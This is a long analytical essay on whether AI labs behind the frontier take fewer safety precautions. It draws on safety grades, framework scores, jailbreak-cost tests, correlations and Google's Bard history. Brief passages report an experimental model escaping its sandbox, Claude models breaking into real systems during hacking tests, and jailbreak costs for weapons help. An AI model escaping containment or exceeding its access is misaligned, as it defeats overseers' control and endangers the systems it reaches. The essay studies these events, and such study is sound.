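Two other measures help to check the grades. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates companies' safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%.

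xAI's written framework, then, scored only slightly below Google's. It matched or nearly matched Google's on identifying and analysing risks but scored far lower on treating them, with 5% against 27%. Meta scored higher than Google because it committed to more specific steps, while Google's framework had more phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues scored promises, not conduct, and they point out that a lab may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. For example, xAI had promised to share the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

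Companies far from the front can evidently still write fairly good policies. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, though SaferAI had helped write its framework. Microsoft and Amazon, with 18% each, also beat xAI.

The other check needs no cooperation from the labs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable way of getting each model to help with chemical, biological or computer attacks. FAR.AI found no such way for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost at more than $14,000. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, less than $300 was enough.

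That result divides the labs differently than the safety grades do. Google DeepMind's grade puts it in the leading group, but its model's safeguards failed along with xAI's. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February and the other three models in June and July, so Google's newer work may be better than this result suggests. Taken at face value, the two most capable models were the two best protected, which fits the claim about trailing labs. This would still happen one time in six if capability and protection were unrelated.

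### Does care go with position?

A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they have nothing to do with each other. The calculation takes the difference, d, between each lab's two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares. With n labs,

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For the six labs that Stanford HAI places in Arena's top tier, the sum is as follows.

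| Lab | Rank on Arena | Rank by safety grade | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/210, or 0.6. This looks like moderate support for the claim that labs nearer the front take more care, but with six labs, randomly ordered grades would produce a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in eight.

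Leaving out xAI raises the correlation to 1 − 12/120, or 0.9, because only Google and OpenAI are then out of order, by one place each, and the squared rank differences add up to 2. So on Arena's ranking, xAI weakens the claim, even though it is the lab people cite most often as proof. If one keeps xAI and leaves out the two Chinese labs, the squared differences for the four American labs add up to 8, and the correlation is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2, which is close to zero.

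Data from four labs could not settle whether falling behind makes labs reckless, even if ranking them by how far behind they are and by how careless they are gave the same order. Four labs can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so chance alone would produce the same order one time in 24. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in 20, so a perfect match would barely pass, and swapping any two labs in one ranking would make it fail.

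The ECI gives different answers from the same grades, as does moving the date by two months.

| Labs compared | Arena, March | ECI, March 31 | ECI, June 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The six labs above | 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| The six without xAI | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All nine graded labs | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.90 |

For the four American labs, switching from Arena to the ECI raises the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8. For all nine labs, the date of the scores matters more than the choice of scale. On March 31, Meta had the lowest ECI score of the nine and the fourth-best grade. Muse Spark then raised Meta to fifth place on the ECI, which accounts for most of the correlation's rise from 0.62 to 0.90.

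The June figure for all nine labs is the fairest because it leaves no lab out and uses the date on which the evidence for the grades ends. A random order would produce a correlation that high only about one time in a thousand. Care and position were correlated in the summer of 2026, at least as the ECI and the institute's panel measure them, but that does not show that position was the cause. The grades also have faults, some of which would make trailing labs look careless even if they were not.

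### Grades that reward openness

The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire took the top five places. If answering were unrelated to the grade, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Careful labs may be more willing to answer, or a lab that answers may get credit for precautions that a silent one also takes. Answering is also one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor practice from poor disclosure. If labs that are behind tend to publish less, perhaps because they have fewer staff to write reports, the grades make them look more careless than they are.

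Dropping the information-sharing and governance domains is one way to see how much this matters. Governance, which covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers, is one of the suspected causes of care, so a grade that includes it will match a lab's governance partly by construction. The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, and converting these to numbers gives slightly lower averages than the official ones. By this rough measure, the leading three labs are 1.45 points ahead of Meta and xAI over all six domains, and 1.34 points ahead over the remaining four.

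The gap barely shrinks, so neither domain explains it. But disclosure also affects the other four domains. Reviewers can credit a lab for its danger tests only if the lab reveals that it ran them, and one indicator in the risk-assessment domain is how openly a lab describes its methods. A better check would use measures that don't depend on what a lab reveals, such as FAR.AI's tests, but these cover only four labs so far, and only misuse.

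### Weak models and safety benchmarks

The current harms domain is the one that covers results rather than promises and procedures. Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C− in it, Meta a D− and xAI an F, so the two Chinese labs scored higher than two American labs with better-documented procedures or more ambitious published frameworks. Four of the domain's nine indicators are sets of safety benchmarks, which test, among other things, whether a model refuses harmful requests, stays honest under pressure and is appropriately confident in its answers.

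A model can fail such tests because it isn't capable enough. It has to recognise a disguised request for help with a crime before it can refuse it. It also has to estimate its own accuracy well if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are to be right 90% of the time. Two labs that take the same care could therefore get different scores because one has a weaker model. Mistral and DeepSeek, which were furthest behind on the ECI in June, also did much worse than the others on these benchmarks.

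This bias makes the claim look better supported, because it lowers the grades of labs that are behind whether or not they are careless. But it cannot explain everything. Alibaba's models did better than the reviewers had expected, even though Alibaba was seven months behind. xAI got an F in large part because of reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of others, including children. A more capable model would not have solved that problem, because preventing it takes filters and a decision to use them.

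One could correct for the bias by comparing models of similar capability from different dates. For example, xAI's Grok 4.5, from July 2026, has an ECI score of 153.9, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has 153.3. If GPT-5.2 did much better on the safety benchmarks, lower capability would not explain Grok 4.5's worse results.

### Whether a weaker model needs fewer safeguards

A lab that is behind can defend weak safeguards by arguing that its marginal risk, the danger its models add to what better models already pose, is small. Several companies include a version of this argument in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, who found that these companies measure their own models' risk relative to that of competitors' models, warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

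The argument is sound if a stronger model will give anyone the same help, because people can then get that help even if a weaker model refuses. A grader with a fixed checklist may also mark a lab down for skipping work that its model is too weak to need.

The argument fails when the stronger model refuses. Suppose the best model would raise a criminal's chance of success by 10 percentage points but helps with only one request in a hundred, for an average increase of 0.1 points. Adding a weaker model that raises the chance by only 6 points but always helps would increase the danger sixtyfold. FAR.AI argues more generally that an attacker refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the least protected models available.

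Judging labs by marginal risk can also excuse all of them at once. If two equally capable models are both unprotected, removing either one changes little because criminals can use the other, so each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is close to zero. Protecting both models would remove most of the danger, but neither developer has a reason to start. It therefore makes more sense to judge a lab by the hazard of its own model, as in the definition of recklessness.

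Even by that standard, the comparison has to account for capability. In FAR.AI's tests, the two models that failed had ECI scores of 154.6 and 153.9, and the two that held up had scores of 162.5 and 161.1. Perhaps Google and xAI protected their models less because the models were less dangerous. The tests cannot rule this out because they include no pair of equally capable models from a leading and a trailing lab, unless Google counts as a leader. If it does, the results suggest that Google was about as lax as xAI when their models were equally capable, although Grok was the easiest of the four to break.

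### Why counting incidents misleads

If carelessness were measured by counting incidents instead of by grades, the leading labs would have looked worst in 2026. The announcement of FAR.AI's leaderboard mentions a leading lab that disclosed that an experimental model had escaped its sandbox, a sealed test environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases.

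A weaker model might have been unable to break in. A lab that ran fewer tests would have given its models fewer opportunities, one that did not check its records would not have noticed, and one that preferred silence would not have told anybody. The number of known incidents depends on all of these:

known incidents = tests × share that go wrong × share the lab notices × share it discloses

Suppose a careful lab runs 1,000 tests, 1% go wrong, and the lab notices and discloses them all, so the public hears of ten incidents. A careless lab runs 100 tests and 4% go wrong, but it notices only half of those and discloses half of what it notices, so the public hears of one. Each of the careless lab's tests is four times as likely to go wrong, yet the lab has a tenth as many publicly known incidents.

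Popularity similarly affects measures of harm to users. The safety index's reviewers considered lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides, including one against OpenAI. A product with hundreds of millions of users will be involved in more tragedies than an equally risky one with a million, so the raw number of lawsuits mostly reflects how many people use the product.

Counting incidents therefore tends to hide recklessness in labs that are behind, while scoring labs on openness or safety benchmarks tends to exaggerate it. For a fair count, incidents would have to be adjusted for the number of tests or users, and every lab would have to have the same duty to report them. Without these conditions, investigating single incidents is more informative than comparing totals, because an investigator can ask what precaution would have prevented each incident and whether the lab skipped it.

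## Who enters the race late and who stays in it

A lab has a safety grade only if someone chose to start it, it has stayed in operation, and the Future of Life Institute chose to grade it. Selection at any of these steps can make trailing labs look reckless.

### Why worried people stay out, and why some join

People who think advanced AI could cause a disaster have a reason not to build it. Suppose potential founders' estimates of the chance of a disaster are spread evenly between 0 and 40%, and only those with an estimate below 10% start a lab. The average estimate among founders is then 5%, compared with 20% for the whole group. Even if none of the founders are callous, they will probably take fewer precautions than the people who stayed out would have taken.

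That filter would make all labs less careful, including the early ones. It would explain why trailing labs do worse only if it were stronger for late entrants, who usually start behind. It might be, because by 2023 a worried researcher could join an existing lab with a safety team without adding another competitor. People who started a new lab anyway may have been less worried, or more eager to run one themselves.

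But a worried person can also conclude that she ought to enter. On her own reckoning, a new lab makes the world safer if

p × b > h

Here p is the chance that her lab builds the AI that matters, b is how much lower the chance of disaster would be if her lab built it instead of a rival, and h is how much she raises the chance of disaster by making the race more crowded. With a 10% chance of winning and a reduction of 20 percentage points, p × b is 2 points, so she should enter if h is less than that. With the same chance of winning, someone who puts the total chance of disaster at 1% could lower it by at most 0.1 points, so the argument appeals mostly to people who are very worried.

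The argument that the race is on anyway also becomes more persuasive to founders as more teams enter. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams that don't know each other's capability, each team's safety level at the highest level of enmity is its capability divided by the number of teams. Adding a third team therefore lowers everyone's safety level by a third, but adding a sixth lowers it by only a sixth.

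The argument's weak point is that founders estimate b themselves. Those who overrate their own care will find the argument convincing more often than they should, so it attracts founders who are both worried and sure of themselves, only some of whom will turn out to be careful.

### What founders gave as their reasons

People who had helped build OpenAI founded four of the labs that entered from 2021 on: Anthropic (2021), xAI (2023), Safe Superintelligence (2024) and Thinking Machines Lab (2025).

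In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2021) called itself an AI safety and research company and said it would focus on research for the time being. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made the fuller argument that somebody who cares about safety has to have very capable models, because the most serious dangers may appear only in them and some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledges that this could speed up the technology it is meant to make safe, but also warns that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

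Musk's reasoning in July 2023 was similar. *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe’s Biggest Mysteries* (Hawley) reports him saying that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as a person, was going to happen, and that one could be a spectator or a participant. A participant could offer a "hopefully better" alternative to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Musk also wanted some government oversight. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports that he thought it undesirable for one company to monopolise AI.

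The two labs differed more in their plans for safety than in their reasons for entering. Anthropic listed research programmes and said it would soon commit to developing models beyond certain capability thresholds only if it could meet safety standards. Musk proposed making an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible, on the theory that it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. This hypothesis about what a future AI would want doesn't specify what a lab should test before a release.

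Safe Superintelligence went furthest in trying to escape competitive pressure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started it with two others to build a single product, a safe superintelligence. The company plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and says its business model insulates it from short-term commercial pressures. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, gave reasons for its founding that had less to do with danger. It wants to make AI easier to understand and to adapt to people's needs. In its founding statement, the company promises to prevent misuse and share safety methods, but does not cite the risk of catastrophe as a reason for founding the company.

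Of the four labs, Thinking Machines came closest to the case of a founder who enters because the danger seems manageable, and xAI was among those that cited the danger. Founders also write founding statements to attract staff and investors, so the statements are weak evidence of what founders believe and weaker evidence of what they will do.

### Are later entrants less careful?

The five American labs started in the order Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The rank correlation between starting early and having a high grade in 2026 is only 0.1, whereas earlier labs should have better grades if late entry were a sign of low caution. Anthropic started fourth and has the highest grade. Without xAI, the correlation is −0.8, so among the other four the later labs mostly did better.

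With only five labs, that result depends on Meta's entry date, which is debatable. Counting from its first Llama model in early 2023, instead of the start of its research group, makes Meta a late entrant with a low grade and raises the correlation across all five labs from 0.1 to 0.6.

The other graded companies give the idea more support. Of the nine, only xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were founded in 2023, and they have the three lowest grades. If founding dates had nothing to do with grades, the chance of that would be 1 in 84. But the 2023 cut-off was chosen after the grades were known, and none of the three companies answered the institute's questionnaire. They have also had less time to write policies and hire safety staff. Being new only partly excuses them, though, since Anthropic was two years old when it announced its plan to tie development to safety standards.

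The deciding factor may be whether a lab started before or after ChatGPT showed how much money there was in the field. But Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines also started after ChatGPT, and the institute has graded neither.

Thinking Machines is the more useful test because it has released models, though they are well behind the leading ones. According to FutureSearch (2026), its two models scored 25 and 26 in October 2026 on an index where the top five scored between 54 and 58. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists the checks done before the first model, Inkling, was released in July. The company and outside testers assessed how much Inkling could help with biological, chemical, nuclear and computer attacks, and included versions whose tendency to refuse had been suppressed. They also looked for deception and sabotage. By the company's figures, Inkling scored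 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests, compared with 65.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 82.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.0% for Claude Fable 5.

A late entrant can evidently be far behind and still test for the worst dangers before a release. It is harder to judge how thorough the tests were. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs. The company also let anyone download the model, which makes its safeguards easier to remove. It justified this partly by arguing that Inkling added no material risk to what other downloadable models already posed, which is the marginal-risk argument again and has the same weakness here as elsewhere.

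### Stated concern and conduct

Musk's record is the clearest reason not to infer how people will act from their concern about AI. He had warned about AI for years, and *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) quotes one of those warnings in its title. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development (Fortune, 2023). The letter came out in late March, but xAI had been incorporated at the beginning of that month, with Musk as director (SmartCompany, 2023).

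This may have been an attempt to slow his rivals while he caught up, or Musk may have wanted a pause without expecting to get one. OpenAI's lawyer favoured the first reading when Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described the lawyer's questions as implying that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in control. An opposing lawyer is hardly a neutral judge of Musk's motives, but xAI's conduct can be judged without settling them, and the company failed the 2026 safety index.

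Anthropic's conduct has matched its founding statements better, though not perfectly. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a critic's argument that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, and then did so with Claude 3 Opus and later models, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. If the critic is right, even the lab with the best grade departed from what its founders had led people to expect, and it did so while moving towards the front, the opposite of what the claim about trailing labs would predict.

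Founders' stated worries therefore cannot be used to measure their caution when comparing labs. An analyst who adjusted for stated worries would treat Musk and the Amodei siblings, who lead Anthropic, as roughly alike, and would wrongly attribute the difference between their labs to something other than caution, such as position in the race.

### Who leaves a careless lab

Staff also choose whether to stay. Suppose a lab has 100 employees, half of them careful, and that each year 40% of the careful ones leave in frustration but only 10% of the others do. The lab fills the vacancies with equal numbers of both kinds. It has about 43 careful employees after one year, 33 after three years, and 20 in the long run. The lab's culture has become much less careful even though no employee has changed their mind and its position in the race may not have changed.

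People who leave a lab can make another lab more careful, and Anthropic is the best-known case. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, its vice-president of safety and policy, left to found it with at least nine colleagues, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. If careful people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the difference between the two labs should have widened. Yet five years later OpenAI still has the second-best grade, so losing such people does not have to ruin a lab's standing.

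xAI has lost more of its founders than any of its rivals could easily match. All 11 people whom Musk recruited as co-founders had reportedly left by March 28, 2026, as The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) recounts. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led research and safety. It is tempting to conclude that the careful people gave up on xAI and left the careless ones in charge.

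The known reasons don't point that way. Greg Yang stepped down because he had Lyme disease, according to Bloomberg's *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that Kyle Kosic joined OpenAI and Igor Babuschkin left to start a venture capital firm, but she called the exact reasons for the wave of departures unclear. Tony Wu left in February 2026, soon after the scandal over Grok's sexual images, but The Decoder (2026) doubted that the two were connected. Ba thanked his boss in a farewell post, but such posts are weak evidence either way.

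The timing also counts against the theory. Grok praised Hitler in the summer of 2025, and the sexual images flooded X, Musk's social network, late that year. Eight of the 11 co-founders, including Ba, were still at xAI when the images appeared, so their later departures cannot have caused either failure.

The departures also can't have made the founding team less careful by selection if all 11 left, because nobody stayed behind to be less careful than those who left. Any selection effect would then depend on who replaced them and which lower-ranking staff left, and outsiders know much less about that.

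One case from those ranks does fit. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June 2026. Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reports his claim that xAI's leaders targeted him because he tried to put guardrails on Grok's development. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that he now heads a think tank focused on AI safety. If his account is true, xAI pushed out a careful employee, who then took his concern elsewhere. But this is one person's allegation, and we can't tell from it how often this happened or whether it happens less at the leading labs.

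Even proof that careful staff had left a lab would not settle whether selection or the lab's position in the race caused its recklessness. Ba reportedly resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. A month later, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). If xAI put more pressure on its researchers because it was behind, and the careful ones left as a result, their departure mediates the effect of falling behind. It counts as selection in the relevant sense only if they would also have left had xAI been leading. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether safety staff leave at a higher rate than other staff, and whether the difference grows after a lab falls behind.

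### Labs that drop out

Exit alone can make trailing labs more careless on average than leading ones, even if a lab's position has no effect on its behavior. Suppose there are 100 trailing labs, 50 careless and 50 cautious. The cautious ones refuse to cut corners and mostly run out of customers, so only 10 of them survive, while 30 of the careless ones do. Of the 40 trailing labs that remain, 75% are careless. If the leading labs also started out half careless and none has dropped out, only 50% of them are careless.

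Only the ratio of the two survival rates matters:

odds of carelessness among survivors = odds at the start × (survival rate of careless labs / survival rate of cautious labs)

Here careless and cautious laggards start out equally common, but 60% of the careless ones survive and only 20% of the cautious ones do, so careless survivors outnumber cautious ones 3 to 1. Two survivors picked at random then have a 56% chance of both being careless, compared with about 25% if exit had been unrelated to caution. With only a handful of labs, it would not be unusual to see two careless laggards, say xAI and Meta.

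The ratio can also be below 1. If scandals and lawsuits drove out most of the careless labs, leaving 30 cautious and 10 careless ones, only 25% of visible laggards would be careless, and a real effect of position could go unnoticed.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on why labs have left. Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and the rest of the company turned to selling AI to businesses. There is no public sign that Inflection left because it refused to cut corners, though it appeared cautious. It had signed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023, and its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, had written a book about containing the dangers of AI. It also had an expensive model to train and little revenue, which may be why it left.

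Adept, which was building AI to operate office software, lost its chief executive and some of his colleagues to Amazon in June 2024. The company said that continuing to build its own large models would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money. Character.AI's founders returned to Google that August, and the company began to rely more on other developers' models. Character.AI had not been especially cautious, and families have since sued it over harm to teenagers. The need for money is a simpler explanation for these exits than caution. Precautions may make a poorly funded lab run out of money slightly sooner, but salaries and chips cost far more.

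Money also explains who has stayed. Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue. Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a coding tool, for $60 billion in August 2026, about 46 times what Inflection had raised in 2023. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Musk told Cursor's staff xAI had "fallen behind" and they were his way to catch up. An owner with less money, however careless, might have had to give up at that point.

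A rich and apparently cautious lab can hold out as well. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by late August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and still had no public product. i-SCOOP notes that Meta had tried and failed to buy it, and that one of its founders, Daniel Gross, joined Meta in July 2025. If Meta had succeeded, a lab with a safety mission would have become part of a lab with a lower grade, and the trailing labs as a group would have immediately looked more careless.

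If labs survive because their owners are rich, and rich owners are no less careful than poor ones, exit does not bias the comparison. Whether rich owners are less careful is a separate question. The known exits give little support to the idea that laggards leave the race because they are cautious.

Some labs retreat only partly. Thinking Machines' founding statement promised frontier models in fields such as science and programming. By July 2026 the company was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported, though it was already training more powerful models. In November, xAI's parent laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. If xAI makes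 fewer images, it may cause fewer scandals and get a better grade without having become more careful.

### Counting the labs that are missing

A lab can also be missing from the comparison because nobody has graded it. If a panel gave Thinking Machines a hypothetical grade of 2.0, the average for the trailing American labs would rise from 0.99 to 1.32, and their gap with the leading three would shrink by about a quarter, from 1.33 points to 1.0. A grade of 0.5 would widen the gap.

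The possible biases run in both directions, and each needs different data.

| Selection | Effect on the apparent link between trailing and carelessness | Data that would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| People who see little danger start labs late | Exaggerates it | Founders' views before they entered, and those of people who considered it and stayed out |
| Worried people start labs late and run them carefully | Hides it | The same, with the precautions each lab took before its first release |
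| Careful staff leave trailing labs for reasons other than position | Exaggerates it | Departure rates of safety staff and other staff at every lab, by month |
| Cautious laggards drop out | Exaggerates it | Precautions of every lab that came near the front, recorded before it left |
| Careless laggards fail after scandals | Hides it | The same, with the reason for each exit |
| Graders leave out careful newcomers | Exaggerates it | Grades for every lab above a fixed level of capability |

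Capability scores with dates, such as the ECI, could supply much of the list of labs. Information about the labs' precautions would have to come from documents written at the time, such as model cards and job advertisements, because people are likely to remember a failed company as better or worse than it was.

An analyst who knows the survival rates can correct for the selection by weighting the surviving labs to represent those that dropped out as well. In the example, one in five cautious labs survived, so each of the 10 survivors counts as five labs. Three in five careless labs survived, so each of those 30 counts as one and two-thirds. The weighted totals are 50 cautious and 50 careless labs, the same as at the start of the race. Without any information about the 60 labs that dropped out, the observer could say only that between 30 and 90 of the original 100 were careless.

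## When caution or carelessness sets a lab's position

Labs that stay in the race can still move up or down because of how careful they are. A lab that spends two months testing a finished model gives its rivals time to release theirs first. Skipping the tests may put a lab ahead, as choosing Unsafe did for players in Fernández Domingos and Han's game, or it may cause a scandal and drive away customers.

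Caution that slows labs down hides a position effect, and carelessness that sets them back exaggerates one. A little algebra shows by how much.

### Two equations that feed each other

Let R be how much more reckless a lab is than average, and G how much further behind the leader it is than average.

R = bG + u

G = cR + v

The position effect, b, is the recklessness that each extra unit of gap adds. The reverse effect, c, is the gap that each extra unit of recklessness adds. The reverse effect is negative if recklessness helps a lab catch up and positive if it sets the lab back. Everything else that makes a lab reckless, such as its founders' temperament, goes into u, and everything else that puts it behind, such as a shortage of chips, goes into v. Suppose that u and v are independent, which rules out confounders, and have the same variance, σ².

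Putting the second equation into the first gives R = b(cR + v) + u. Collecting the terms in R, and doing the same for G, gives

R = (u + bv) / (1 − bc)

G = (v + cu) / (1 − bc)

A simple regression of R on G finds a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of G. The covariance is (b + c)σ² / (1 − bc)² and the variance of G is (1 + c²)σ² / (1 − bc)², so

slope = (b + c) / (1 + c²)

Suppose the true effect of position, b, is 0.5. Without reverse causation, c is 0 and the regression estimate is correct, at 0.5. If c is −0.5, the estimate is 0 / 1.25, or 0. If c is +0.5, the estimate is 1 / 1.25, or 0.8.

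Four imaginary labs show how this happens. Two have reckless founders (u = 1) and two have cautious ones (u = −1). In each pair, one lab has bad luck (v = 1) and the other has good luck (v = −1).

| Lab | G and R if recklessness helps (c = −0.5) | G and R if recklessness hurts (c = +0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless, unlucky | 0.4 and 1.2 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Reckless, lucky | −1.2 and 0.4 | −0.67 and 0.67 |
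| Cautious, unlucky | 1.2 and −0.4 | 0.67 and −0.67 |
| Cautious, lucky | −0.4 and −1.2 | −2.0 and −2.0 |

When recklessness helps, the lab furthest behind is the one held back by both caution and bad luck, and the lab furthest ahead is reckless and lucky. Of the two labs in the middle, the more reckless one is further behind. The best-fit line through all four is therefore flat, even though falling behind makes each lab more reckless.

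When recklessness hurts a lab's position, the reckless, unlucky lab falls further behind, which makes it more reckless still. It ends up furthest behind and most reckless, while the cautious, lucky lab ends up furthest ahead and least reckless. The line through the four labs is then too steep, so it overstates how much falling behind increases recklessness.

Collecting data on more labs of these four kinds, even a million, would give the same wrong slopes. Comparing labs with the same founders but different luck gives the true effect of 0.5, which is why position shocks are so useful. In the middle column, the two reckless labs differ by 1.6 in gap and 0.8 in recklessness, a ratio of 0.5. The right-hand column gives the same ratio.

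The error shrinks as more of the gap comes from other things, such as money, chips and luck. If v has nine times the variance of u, the two wrong answers move from 0 and 0.8 to 0.43 and 0.54, much closer to the truth. So the error depends both on whether precautions speed a lab up or slow it down and on how large that effect is compared with the others.

### Google's chatbot, from LaMDA to Bard

Google had a chatbot, LaMDA, well before ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer, started it as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of model behind ChatGPT and its rivals, joined him. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the team wanted at least a limited release. A former product manager said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

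In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, showed two recorded conversations with LaMDA on stage. He later asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but would not promise to release their chatbot. They left at the end of the year and founded the company behind Character.AI. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea after he caused a controversy by concluding that LaMDA was sentient. In August Google let the public try LaMDA, but only in a few structured scenarios, as Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* recounts.

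OpenAI then released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. At a staff meeting in December, employees asked whether Google had missed its chance. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, replied that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of the risk to its reputation, according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

That caution did not last long. Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* reports that Pichai later denied issuing a code red himself but said others had probably sent emails announcing one. On February 6, 2023, he announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, which went first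 to "trusted testers" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). Google opened it to the public in March.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) gives the most detailed account of what changed inside the company. It reprints a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. Google scored products on several measures of readiness before releasing them. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her team that a fairness score of 80% or 85%, rather than 99%, might be enough for a new product, though child safety still required 100%.

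In February nearly 7,000 employees viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. In March Gennai overruled members of her team who had judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm. She replied that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

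### Which half of the story holds up

Both equations seem to apply to this sequence, with Google's caution causing it to lose its position and that loss then making it less cautious. The evidence for each effect is different.

A release in May 2022 would have come six months before ChatGPT, so Google probably lost first place in chatbots by holding back. It is less clear that concern about harm was the main reason. Fox Business reported that executives also feared for the company's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Grant and Metz explained that somebody who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an ad. A company that holds back a product to protect its ad business can fall behind without having been careful about harm.

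Google's leaders have since given mixed explanations. Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company was "too scared" to show people chatbots because they say dumb things. He also said that Google had invested too little in computing power for them, a reason unrelated to caution. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Pichai said in October 2025 that the chatbot still had many problems and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later anyway. If he is right, caution about an unfinished product delayed Google by only those few months, but that was enough to lose first place.

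The second half has better evidence, since one company changed its standards within about four months under the same chief executive, and witnesses described specific changes. But there is no comparison group, and ChatGPT both put Google behind and showed that people would happily use a chatbot that made things up. Pichai recalled being excited by the launch because "the window had shifted". An error-prone chatbot was now less of a threat to Google's reputation, so Google might have relaxed its standards even if it had still been ahead.

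A change in public tolerance could explain the lower bar for fairness. Haste seems a better explanation for why the company moved Trust and Safety staff to product work and why, according to employees, managers told ethics staff not to get in the way.

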